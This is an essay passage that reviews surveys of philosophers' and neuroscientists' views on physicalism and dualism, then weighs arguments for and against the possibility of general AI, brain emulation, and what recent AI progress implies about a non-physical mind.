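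Specialists in the philosophy of mind are not much more united than other philosophers. Among those who chose a side, 66.6 per cent of specialists were physicalists, compared with 60.8 per cent of the others. Belief in God is more closely related to their views. Its correlation with physicalism was −0.52, where −1 would mean that the two never went together. Belief in God may make an immaterial soul seem more plausible, or doubts about physicalism may make God seem more plausible, and a survey cannot show which comes first.

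A separate question about consciousness, which 1,020 philosophers answered, gives a better idea of what the non-physicalists believe.

| View of consciousness | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Functionalism: it depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of | 33.0% |
| Dualism | 22.0% |
| Identity theory: conscious states are brain states | 13.3% |
| Panpsychism | 7.5% |
| Eliminativism: it does not exist, at least as people usually conceive of it | 4.5% |

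Respondents could choose more than one view, and more than a fifth gave some other answer. In *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (Conscience and Consciousness), the philosopher Philip Goff, a panpsychist, concludes that about three-quarters of non-physicalists are dualists and a quarter are panpsychists, which is a fair approximation, although some panpsychists call themselves physicalists. Goff's impression is that most of the dualists are property dualists like Chalmers rather than believers in souls, but the organisers did not ask dualists which kind they were.

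Goff also noticed that although 7.5 per cent of respondents favoured panpsychism, only 2 per cent said that particles were conscious, which panpsychists are usually taken to believe. He suspects that respondents were thinking of evidence from neuroscience when they answered the question about particles, but were choosing a solution to the hard problem when they answered the other question. If he is right, even professional philosophers' answers depend on what a question brings to mind.

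### Why neuroscientists agreed with conflicting statements

*Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 2,657 neuroscientists. They rated each of five statements separately, from total disagreement to total agreement, instead of choosing one position. The statements had no labels such as "dualism".

| Statement, in brief | Position it represents | Agreed partly or totally |
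|---|---|---|
| All mental activity reduces to the working of the brain | Reductive physicalism | 63.6% |
| A person is one reality, but mental activity does not reduce entirely to the nervous system | Non-reductive physicalism | 42.9% |
| A person is a unity with distinct but inseparable mental and biological dimensions | Dual-aspect monism | 40.9% |
| A person consists of a physical reality and a mental one, which interact | Dualism | 36.7% |
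| A person is a set of functions that different physical materials could carry out | Functionalism | 34.7% |

The percentages add up to 219, so the average respondent agreed with about two of the five statements. Someone can consistently think that the brain does all our thinking and that another material could do the same job. But the first two statements contradict each other, and their percentages add up to 106.6, so at least about 6 per cent of respondents must have agreed with both.

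Someone can accept the dualist statement without being a dualist, because it does not say that the mental reality is non-physical or that it could exist without the body. A physicalist who thinks of mind and body as something like software and hardware could partly agree with it and be counted in the 36.7 per cent. That figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many neuroscientists are dualists. The 63.6 per cent figure may also underestimate the share who are physicalists, since many physicalists deny that the mental "reduces" to anything.

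The more serious problem is that the respondents chose themselves. The researchers emailed 280,225 people who had published in neuroscience journals over the previous ten years. Nearly a fifth of the emails bounced, and only 1.39 per cent of the remaining recipients responded. The margin of error for a random sample of 2,657 people, about two percentage points, therefore doesn't apply. The respondents were mostly men, mostly over forty and mostly from Western Europe or North America, and nearly half were atheists or agnostics. Most religious groups in the survey were less reductionist than the atheists, so a different religious mix would have given a different result. The invitation may also have attracted people who already cared about the mind–brain problem, and it is hard to guess which side that would favour.

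Navarro-Peña and colleagues also asked how common each position was among neuroscientists. About 74 per cent said that reductive physicalism was frequent or very frequent. The researchers infer that neuroscientists overestimate their colleagues' support for it, but this does not follow, because even if every respondent knew that exactly 63.6 per cent of neuroscientists held the view, all of them might correctly call it frequent. The answers do suggest that most respondents regard physicalism as the normal view in their field. A standard textbook by Eric Kandel and others, which the researchers quote, also presents it that way, describing the mind as "a set of operations carried out by the brain".

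### Agreement about the brain, disagreement about computation

Neuroscientists are much less united on whether the brain works by computation. On a scale from 0 to 10, those surveyed gave the computational theory an average rating of 5.4 as a framework for understanding the brain, and 44 per cent said it was useful in their own research. Support was stronger among people working in cognitive and computational neuroscience and weaker among older researchers. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), a podcast episode from December, two neuroscientists and a philosopher debated whether and how brains "compute" cognition. Researchers can reject the computational theory without rejecting physicalism, as Penrose and Searle do.

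Only 21.9 per cent of the neuroscientists agreed that advances in their field would make it possible to transfer a person's mental activity to a synthetic device. Some of the others may have thought this possible in principle but doubted that the technology would achieve it. According to PhilPapers, 27.5 per cent of philosophers thought that a person whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation would survive, and 54.2 per cent thought the person would die. But someone who thinks the original person would die can still expect the emulation to think perfectly well.

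Respondents were somewhat more confident about explaining cognition than experience. Among the neuroscientists, 49.5 per cent agreed that their science could already identify, or would one day identify, the brain activity that goes with any mental process, such as a belief or a decision, while 38.2 per cent expected an explanation of subjective experience. Both figures are lower than the 63.6 per cent who thought that all mental activity reduces to the brain, so many respondents must believe that the brain produces all mental activity but doubt that neuroscientists will ever explain how. On average, respondents estimated that science had understood 32 per cent of the brain.

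Most neuroscientists also believe in free will. When asked whether people lack freedom because the nervous system determines their behaviour, 17.5 per cent agreed and 59.3 per cent disagreed. This is weak evidence that they share Penfield's view that the will lay beyond the brain, because many people are compatibilists, who think that a choice can be free even if physical causes determine it. In the PhilPapers survey, 59.2 per cent of philosophers were compatibilists.

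### Students, health workers and the public

Researchers have surveyed other groups with different questions, so only rough comparisons are possible. Navarro-Peña and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 53 per cent of Brazilian psychiatrists and 40 per cent of European health workers held materialist views. Researchers surveyed the psychiatrists at a congress in 2014 and again after a debate there, when their answers were less reductive. If a single debate can change the result, many of them probably had no firm view.

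Riekki, Lindeman and Lipsanen (2013), in *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs*, surveyed 850 Finnish volunteers. The volunteers agreed most with statements that mind and brain are different in kind but depend on each other (an average of 3.34 on a scale from 1 to 5), less with statements that they are fundamentally the same (3.09), and least with dualist statements (2.61). The volunteers came from student mailing lists and internet message boards, and 38 per cent belonged to no religious denomination, so they were probably less inclined to dualism than Finns in general. Those who favoured dualism were more likely to believe in an afterlife and in paranormal events.

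Many people choose a middle position when a questionnaire includes one. In *Do Personality Features Influence Our Intuitions of the Mind-Body Problem?*, a small pilot study, researchers could classify 116 participants, of whom 68 were non-reductive materialists, 36 were reductive materialists and 12 were dualists.

Belief in life after death is more common than these figures suggest. Riekki and colleagues cite the World Values Survey, in which 73 per cent of Americans and 43 per cent of Europeans surveyed between 1991 and 2004 said they thought an afterlife was possible. Some of them may have been thinking of bodily resurrection, which does not require a separate soul.

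Riekki and colleagues report that 44 per cent of the psychology students in a study by the psychologist Keith Stanovich agreed that thought processes cannot be brain processes. This is the result closest to the question of intelligence, because the statement concerns thinking rather than experience or life after death. But nobody has put the statement to a large sample of philosophers or neuroscientists.

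### Do physicalists secretly believe in souls?

Berent and Sansiveri (2025) argue in *Are You a Closet Dualist?* that dualism persists even in people who reject it. In three of their five experiments, a word such as "idea", "hand", "brick" or "smoke" appeared on a screen with a pair of labels, such as "mind" and "airy". Participants had to decide quickly whether the word fitted either label. They recognised mind words better when the other label was "airy" than when it was "solid". For body words, "solid" generally helped more.

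In the last two experiments, participants also filled in questionnaires about the mind and the afterlife. Sixteen people in one experiment and 28 in the other scored as physicalists on both questionnaires, and they too associated the mind with airy things. Berent and Sansiveri call the first group "staunch" physicalists, which is too strong, because the two groups averaged 2.65 and 2.77 on the mind–body questionnaire, where 1 was the most physicalist score and 3 was neutral.

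The association may also have little to do with souls. A physicalist might group ideas with airy things, along with songs and computer programs, because none of them are solid objects. The experiments give a plausible explanation of why dualism comes naturally to people, which is a reason not to treat its popularity as strong evidence for it. But a belief that comes naturally can still be true, so the experiments do not show that dualism is false.

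### Eccles, Penfield and Koch

Dualists often point out that some distinguished neuroscientists have agreed with them. The best examples are Eccles and Penfield, who knew the brain as well as anyone of their time, so one cannot dismiss dualism as mere ignorance of neuroscience. But both died before researchers had recorded neurons in people doing arithmetic, and their arguments have not held up well.

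Christof Koch is a more recent dissenter of a different kind. He spent years with Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, looking for the brain activity that underlies consciousness. By 2012, in *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist*, he had come to see consciousness as a fundamental property that can't be derived from anything simpler. In his 2019 book, *The Feeling of Life Itself: Why Consciousness Is Widespread but Can't Be Computed*, he separates consciousness from intelligence and allows that computers could match human intelligence without experiencing anything. His change of mind therefore doesn't support the claim that intelligence has a non-physical part.

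### What the surveys imply about intelligence

None of these expert surveys included a question about whether intelligence needs something non-physical. But if the whole mind is physical, as physicalists believe, then intelligence is too. So at least half of the philosophers who answered, or very nearly half after the corrections, reject a non-physical part of intelligence. The neuroscientists' survey is slightly more direct, because the statement that 63.6 per cent accepted mentions thoughts as well as feelings.

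Some of the remaining philosophers, like Chalmers, think that only experience is non-physical, so they can agree that human intelligence is physical. In the PhilPapers survey, 24.4 per cent of respondents thought that zombies were possible, so they must accept that something purely physical could be intelligent. Nobody has measured how many non-physicalists limit their claim to experience, but if we guess that half do, about 68 per cent of philosophers would think that human intelligence is physical.

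A few other results suggest that belief in an immaterial intellect is uncommon among these philosophers. Only 12 wrote in hylomorphism, the view of Aristotle and Aquinas, as their answer to the question about consciousness. Asked which dead philosophers they identified with, 56 of the 1,785 respondents named Aquinas and 48 named Descartes. Another question, close to the subject of Ross's argument, was what makes a thought be about something. In response, 13.7 per cent said that nothing more basic explains it, and even that answer is compatible with physicalism. However, 18.9 per cent of respondents believed in God, and many of them may also believe in a soul that thinks.

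Doubts about machine understanding are a poor guide to what people think about souls. In the PhilPapers survey, 67.1 per cent said Searle's Chinese room involves no understanding, more than twice the share of non-physicalists. Many physicalists must therefore have given this answer, as Searle's own view would suggest.

A better survey question would be whether an exact physical copy of a mathematician, with nothing non-physical added, could prove the same theorems. Chalmers and Egnor are both non-physicalists, but Chalmers could answer yes, while Egnor would have to answer no.

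### How much weight to give the experts

Expert opinion is most useful when experts can check their answers. Neuroscientists can check which part of the brain a task depends on, but they cannot yet rule out a small non-physical influence on that part. Philosophers often disagree about an argument's premises, though they can check whether it is valid. The correlation with religion also suggests that many people on both sides did not get their answer from their professional work.

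The majority view still gives someone who knows nothing else about the subject a reason to expect that human intelligence is physical. Neuroscientists have strong professional reasons to look for anything that the known workings of the brain cannot explain, since finding it would greatly advance their careers. Yet most of those who replied think that the brain alone accounts for the mind, and few seem to find the idea of a soul useful in their research. Their opinions should carry much less weight with someone who has already considered the evidence from physics, brain damage and recordings, because the experts are largely responding to the same evidence, and counting their opinions in full would count it twice.

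## What follows for building general intelligence

If human intelligence is physical, then at least one kind of matter, suitably arranged, can solve new problems in most of the domains that people deal with. This is the usual reason for thinking that engineers could build something that does the same. The argument runs:

- Physical processes produce human intelligence.
- Whatever physical processes produce, some artefact could in principle produce.
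- Some artefact could therefore, in principle, have general intelligence.

The second premise is plausible because the same laws of physics apply to grown and assembled matter. In the extreme case, the artefact would be an atom-for-atom copy of a living mathematician. If physicalism is true, the copy would prove theorems as well as the original.

But something can be possible in principle and still be impractical. No law of physics forbids people from making a star, but nobody is going to collect the 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms of gas needed to make one as massive as the sun. Similarly, the conclusion leaves open whether the artefact could be a digital computer, whether anyone could work out how to build it, and how long that would take.

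### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued for the stronger conclusion that human-level AI will exist, although he is a dualist about consciousness. His emulation argument runs:

- The human brain is a machine.
- Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
- If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
- So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something stops people from using this ability.

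Chalmers defined a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, as the parts of every organ other than the brain seem to. Emulating the brain meant simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" meant within centuries, and the possible obstacles included disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

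His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence much faster. Some people call this an existence proof, just as birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

But evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, and we cannot infer from our own existence whether it did, because creatures who wonder how intelligence evolved will live on a planet where it evolved, no matter how rare such planets are. This objection is weaker for engineers, who can study the brains that evolution has already produced instead of repeating the whole search.

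Chalmers answers two groups of sceptics by limiting his claims. His conclusion is compatible with Penrose's view because an artificial intelligence need not be a computer. It is also compatible with Searle's because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, and machines that behaved intelligently would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. The objection he considers most important is that something non-physical affects the brain and that nobody can emulate or create it. He sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

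### From possible to soon

People often go straight from "the brain is physical" to "human-level AI is coming," but this involves at least five claims, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | What it means | Who doubts or denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | Some artefact, of whatever material, could have general intelligence | Descartes, Menuge |
| Computable | A digital computer could have it | Penrose |
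| Learnable | People could find the right program with a feasible amount of data and time | Landgrebe and Smith; van Rooij and colleagues |
| Affordable | Somebody could pay for the data, hardware and energy | Anyone who thinks the only route is to copy a human brain |
| Soon | All this will happen within a few decades | Many people who accept the other four |

Physicalism supports only the claim in the top row. A thorough physicalist can still think that no one will ever build a general intelligence, and several of the most determined sceptics about AI hold both views.

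### Are brains too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith say that general AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They believe that engineers will never match even the general abilities of a crow. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue as follows:

- The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
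- To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
- Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- General AI is therefore impossible.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) define a complex system as one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. The weather is a familiar example. They rely most on the claim that complex systems are not *ergodic*. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

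They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies your money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so a large crowd of players gains 5 per cent per round on average. But a player who wins and loses equally often multiplies their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5 per cent per round. After 100 rounds, the typical player has about 50 pence left from a £100 stake, but the expected value is about £13,000 because a few extremely lucky players raise the average.

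The point matters for machine learning because a program learns by reducing its average error on past examples:

> R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the program, xᵢ is one of n examples, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. A low average error on past examples guarantees good results later only if the later examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that no sample of the past can represent.

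This limits what anyone can guarantee about a trained system. But a person's experience is also a sample of the past, and people still manage in new situations. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain can respond well to situations it has not been prepared for, and they call this ability intelligence. They also call their position a version of strict materialism. Their view therefore implies that a physical system can handle a world that is not ergodic, so their argument depends on the claim that nobody could build another such system.

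The weak premise is that engineers need a predictive model of human intelligence before they can build its equal. Evolution produced brains without any model. Developers of a language model likewise write a training procedure and do not need a theory that predicts the trained network's output. Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that they considered and rejected the alternatives to emulation, but the success of trained networks has made that rejection much harder to defend.

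In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also answer physicists who argue that a computer could simulate the brain because it could simulate any physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. They claim that nobody can get the equations and the starting state, not that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable for someone who had them, so their doubt belongs in the third row of the table and not the second.

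They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events and would be no better at forecasting an unpredictable world. That is true, but the person whose brain it copied would have the same difficulty, and an emulation would need to cope with the world only as well as that person does.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, one of the most detailed replies to the book, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) points out that Landgrebe and Smith repeatedly say that no *existing* or *known* mathematics can model the brain. This would show at most that the task is impossible in practice with present methods. Landgrebe and Smith anticipated the objection. They compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine, and say that modelling the brain would take discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus. But a perpetual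 motion machine would break a known law of physics, and they have not identified a law or theorem that general AI would break.

Rapaport also questions whether a general AI would need to be a perfect model of anything. The book holds self-driving cars to the standard of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which human drivers do not meet either. A self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than people do. Human intelligence varies, and a machine only has to fall within the human range. Rapaport sees the purpose of AI as finding out how much of cognition is computable, which does not require copying a brain. This seems to be the decisive reply, because the argument from the brain's complexity assumes that a general AI must model the brain perfectly.

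### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her colleagues grant that human cognition is a form of computation, which most sceptics reject. On that assumption, a program with human abilities exists in the mathematical sense. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), they say they have proved that finding such a program by learning from data is infeasible.

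They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can sample as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, with no errors in the data, and she can use any method of machine learning that anyone will ever invent. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that does slightly better than chance at choosing something a person might do:

> Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

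In this formula, s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small improvement on that rate, which may shrink, but not too quickly, as the situations get longer.

The proof connects Ingenia's task to a problem that computer scientists know to be hard. The input is a set of strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the goal is to determine which is true. If Ingenia had a fast method that always worked, anyone could use it to solve this problem quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for problems this hard, so Ingenia's method should not exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system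 built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the step that links the two problems. The labelled strings can follow almost any pattern, including patterns designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic code. Ingenia's data come from people, whose behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof shows that no method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is unlearnable.

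Guerzhoy shows the flaw by applying the same proof to other tasks. If the argument worked, it would also show that no program could learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet into categories. Programs have done this since 2012. It would even show that no program could learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular pattern is hard to learn. They would also have to account for learning systems that have a built-in tendency to look for the right kind of pattern. Image-recognition networks, for example, learn quickly partly because their design suits the structure of images. Guerzhoy doubts that a repair is possible, but does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

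There is some direct evidence that much of it is. Language models learn to predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that impressive results like these cannot scale up to human-level cognition, but their argument relies on the proof that Guerzhoy criticised. Their separate complaint about psychology is stronger. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) warn against mistaking AI systems for minds or theories of the mind. A machine could solve every problem that people solve and still be a poor guide to how people solve them.

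### How close anyone is to emulating a brain

The most literal way to build an intelligent artefact would be to copy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which behaves like the original because it has the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only matches the original's outputs. A language model trained on a person's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either remember or report that it could not.

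To emulate a brain, researchers have to map its wiring, record what its neurons do, and build a working model from both. They have got much further with small animals than with large ones. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with the fruit fly map described in *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

| Animal | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Activity recorded at once |
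|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps, the largest with over 166,000 neurons | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged; corrections under way in 2025 | About 80 per cent of the brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons, or 1 per cent |
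| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex | Tiny areas, in patients |

Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. The recordings that come closest are too slow to detect individual nerve impulses and last only minutes or hours. Wiring maps usually leave out the molecules that determine how strongly each synapse acts. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still do not know which biological details a brain emulation needs, and they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

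In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and ate. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the brain as a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, based on a map of a real fly's brain. The company connected it to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. When a virtual leg touched sugar, the program activated the matching taste neurons. Every 15 milliseconds, it read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and used this activity to steer the fly, set its speed or start it feeding.

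The wiring did less than the video suggested. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The fly's simulated vision barely affected its behaviour, and the model had no hunger, hormones or learning. Eon Systems listed these limits and said the simulated fly did not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce an animal's behaviour.

According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, biologist Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington attached a model of a worm's nervous system to the same kind of virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between them. The virtual fly walked, even though a worm's nervous system has no legs to control. A randomly wired brain might do as well, so a walking fly is poor evidence that the brain model is right. A better test would be whether the model predicts what happens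 when researchers switch particular neurons on or off in a living fly.

Another difficulty is deciding what to copy. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026. The map suggests that many local circuits share the control of behaviour, so an emulation of the brain alone might leave out some of the circuits involved.

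Mapping the wiring of a human brain would still be enormously expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues report that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. If the cost per neuron fell by the same factor again, the total would be about $52 billion, which a rich country could afford. Before compression, the images would take up at least two zettabytes, enough to fill a billion two-terabyte drives. The map would also show only the wiring, and no known method can record the activity of every neuron in a living human brain.

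Some projects aim for something less exact. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford University plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people, collected over five years. Such scans cannot distinguish individual neurons, so even a very successful model would be a simulation in Zanichelli's sense.

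If physicalism is true, emulating a human brain is therefore physically possible, but it is not affordable and will probably not happen soon. We can infer little from this about when general AI will arrive by other means. Developers built the most capable AI systems of 2026 by training large networks on text and on problems whose answers a computer could check, and they did not need a map of a brain to do so.

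### Would a non-physical mind rule out general AI?

General AI might be possible even if human intelligence had a non-physical part, although many people on both sides assume otherwise. A non-physical part would defeat the argument from physicalism, but an artefact might still be intelligent, just as streets can be wet without rain.

The non-physical part of intelligence, if there is one, might do something computable. Suppose that a soul finds the lemma a mathematician needs by working through possibilities according to rules. A computer could follow the same rules and get the same result, even though the soul is not made of matter. To rule this out, a dualist has to show that the soul's work is not computable, which does not follow from its being non-physical.

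Even if the soul's work were not computable, a machine might get the same results in a different way, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Penrose argued that there is no other way to reach some mathematical truths, but he has not convinced most logicians. Nobody has offered a comparable argument for the other things people do, such as diagnosing an illness or running a company.

The machine might also have a soul. In his 1950 paper, Alan Turing discussed the objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines. Turing did not accept any part of this, but he answered it on its own terms. He thought it seriously restricted God's power, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant or a machine with a suitable brain. People who built such machines would not be usurping God's power to create souls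 any more than parents do. Both would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

Turing's reply shows that belief in souls does not by itself rule out thinking machines, but it gives engineers no way to ensure that a machine receives a soul. Most dualists would say that parents cannot ensure this for a child either. Chalmers, a property dualist, does not rely on God to provide a soul, because he expects experience to come with the right organisation.

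Dualism alone therefore does not imply that general AI is impossible. That conclusion also requires that the non-physical part does something general intelligence needs, that no physical process could achieve the same results, and that no artefact could acquire a non-physical part of its own. Menuge tried to supply these premises with his five powers, but his claims about performance were the weakest part of his case.

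### Dualists who expect machines to perform well

Some people who believe the intellect is immaterial do not claim that machines will perform worse than humans. Ross, for example, denied that adding machines add, but he did not deny that they get the right answers.

The Catholic Church takes a related position. In January 2025 the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It follows Aquinas in describing the human being as a unity of body and soul, and distinguishes step-by-step reasoning from grasping a truth directly. It says that people who call a machine intelligent mean that it performs certain tasks, whereas human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, relationships with others, and openness to what is true and good. A machine would therefore not be thinking in this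 sense, however many tasks it performed.

*Antiqua et nova* mentions things that AI cannot currently do, such as exercise moral discernment. But its main distinction would still hold if AI systems matched people on every test, so progress in AI does not undermine it. For the same reason, people who accept the note should not treat it as a forecast of what machines will be unable to do.

Whether intelligence is physical and whether machines can match it are thus separate questions, and people have defended every combination of answers.

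| | Machines could match human performance | Machines could not |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence is wholly physical | Daniel Dennett; Searle, who doubts only that a program would understand | Landgrebe and Smith; Penrose, for digital computers |
| Human intelligence has a non-physical part | Ross, at least for arithmetic and logic | Descartes; Menuge |

Chalmers is a dualist, but he belongs in the top left-hand box because he thinks only experience is non-physical. Knowing whether a person is a dualist or a physicalist is surprisingly little help in working out whether general AI is possible.

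### How much work AI leaves for a soul

AI systems can nevertheless provide some evidence about the human mind. When a machine does a task by purely physical means, that shows the task requires nothing non-physical. By late 2026, machines could do many things that people had once thought beyond them. Language models answer sensibly on almost any subject, which Descartes thought was, for all practical purposes, impossible for a machine. AI agents often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI systems have also proved some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics.

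Landgrebe and Smith doubt that test scores show general ability. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official answers from memory, presumably because they had seen them in training. Leading models at first solved only about 23 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder test that used non-public code, compared with more than 70 per cent on the older test.

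These are good reasons to distrust a particular score, although a test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look worse than it is. Landgrebe and Smith say that flawed tests do not show that the ability is missing. They predict that tests made of new material will show that machines cannot cope with anything absent from their training. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against this, because no model could have memorised a proof that nobody had written. They could answer that mathematics has fixed rules and that their argument concerns conversation, social life and other open-ended situations. That is a narrower claim, and fluent conversation with machines is already a problem for it.

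Machines have not yet been shown to have some abilities at a human level. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) lists several that current tests largely fail to measure, including knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, learning throughout life, switching flexibly between tasks, and understanding other people. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) likewise argues that intelligence involves far more than language, and points to young children as evidence. *Cognitive Dark Matter* suggests that AI's abilities are uneven because some brain functions shape behaviour in ways that are hard to infer from the behaviour alone, so a system trained on what people say and do gets little information about them. A dualist could instead attribute the missing abilities to the soul. The paper proposes collecting data from brains to fill the gap. If training on such data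 improved the missing abilities, it would be hard to maintain that they come from outside the brain.

The evidence from AI is indirect, because it concerns what matter can do and not what happens in people. A machine that writes a proof shows that writing one does not require a soul, but leaves open whether human mathematicians use one. Brain damage and recordings from neurons are better evidence about people, since they involve the human brain itself. AI does provide an answer to those who believe in a soul because they find it incredible that any arrangement of matter could reason.

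A dualist could also reply that language models learned from vast amounts of human writing. If immaterial intellects helped to produce that writing, the models may be reusing the results of work that no physical system did. This is a fair point about abilities that consist mainly of repeating what people have written, but it is much less convincing about new proofs, because human writing contained the tools for them but not the answer.

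Researchers could test the reply by training systems without human examples, as they have already done for games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules, by playing against itself, and within hours it was beating one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Nobody has yet produced general intelligence this way. People would fail the test too, since a child who never heard or read anyone else's words would not grow up to prove theorems.
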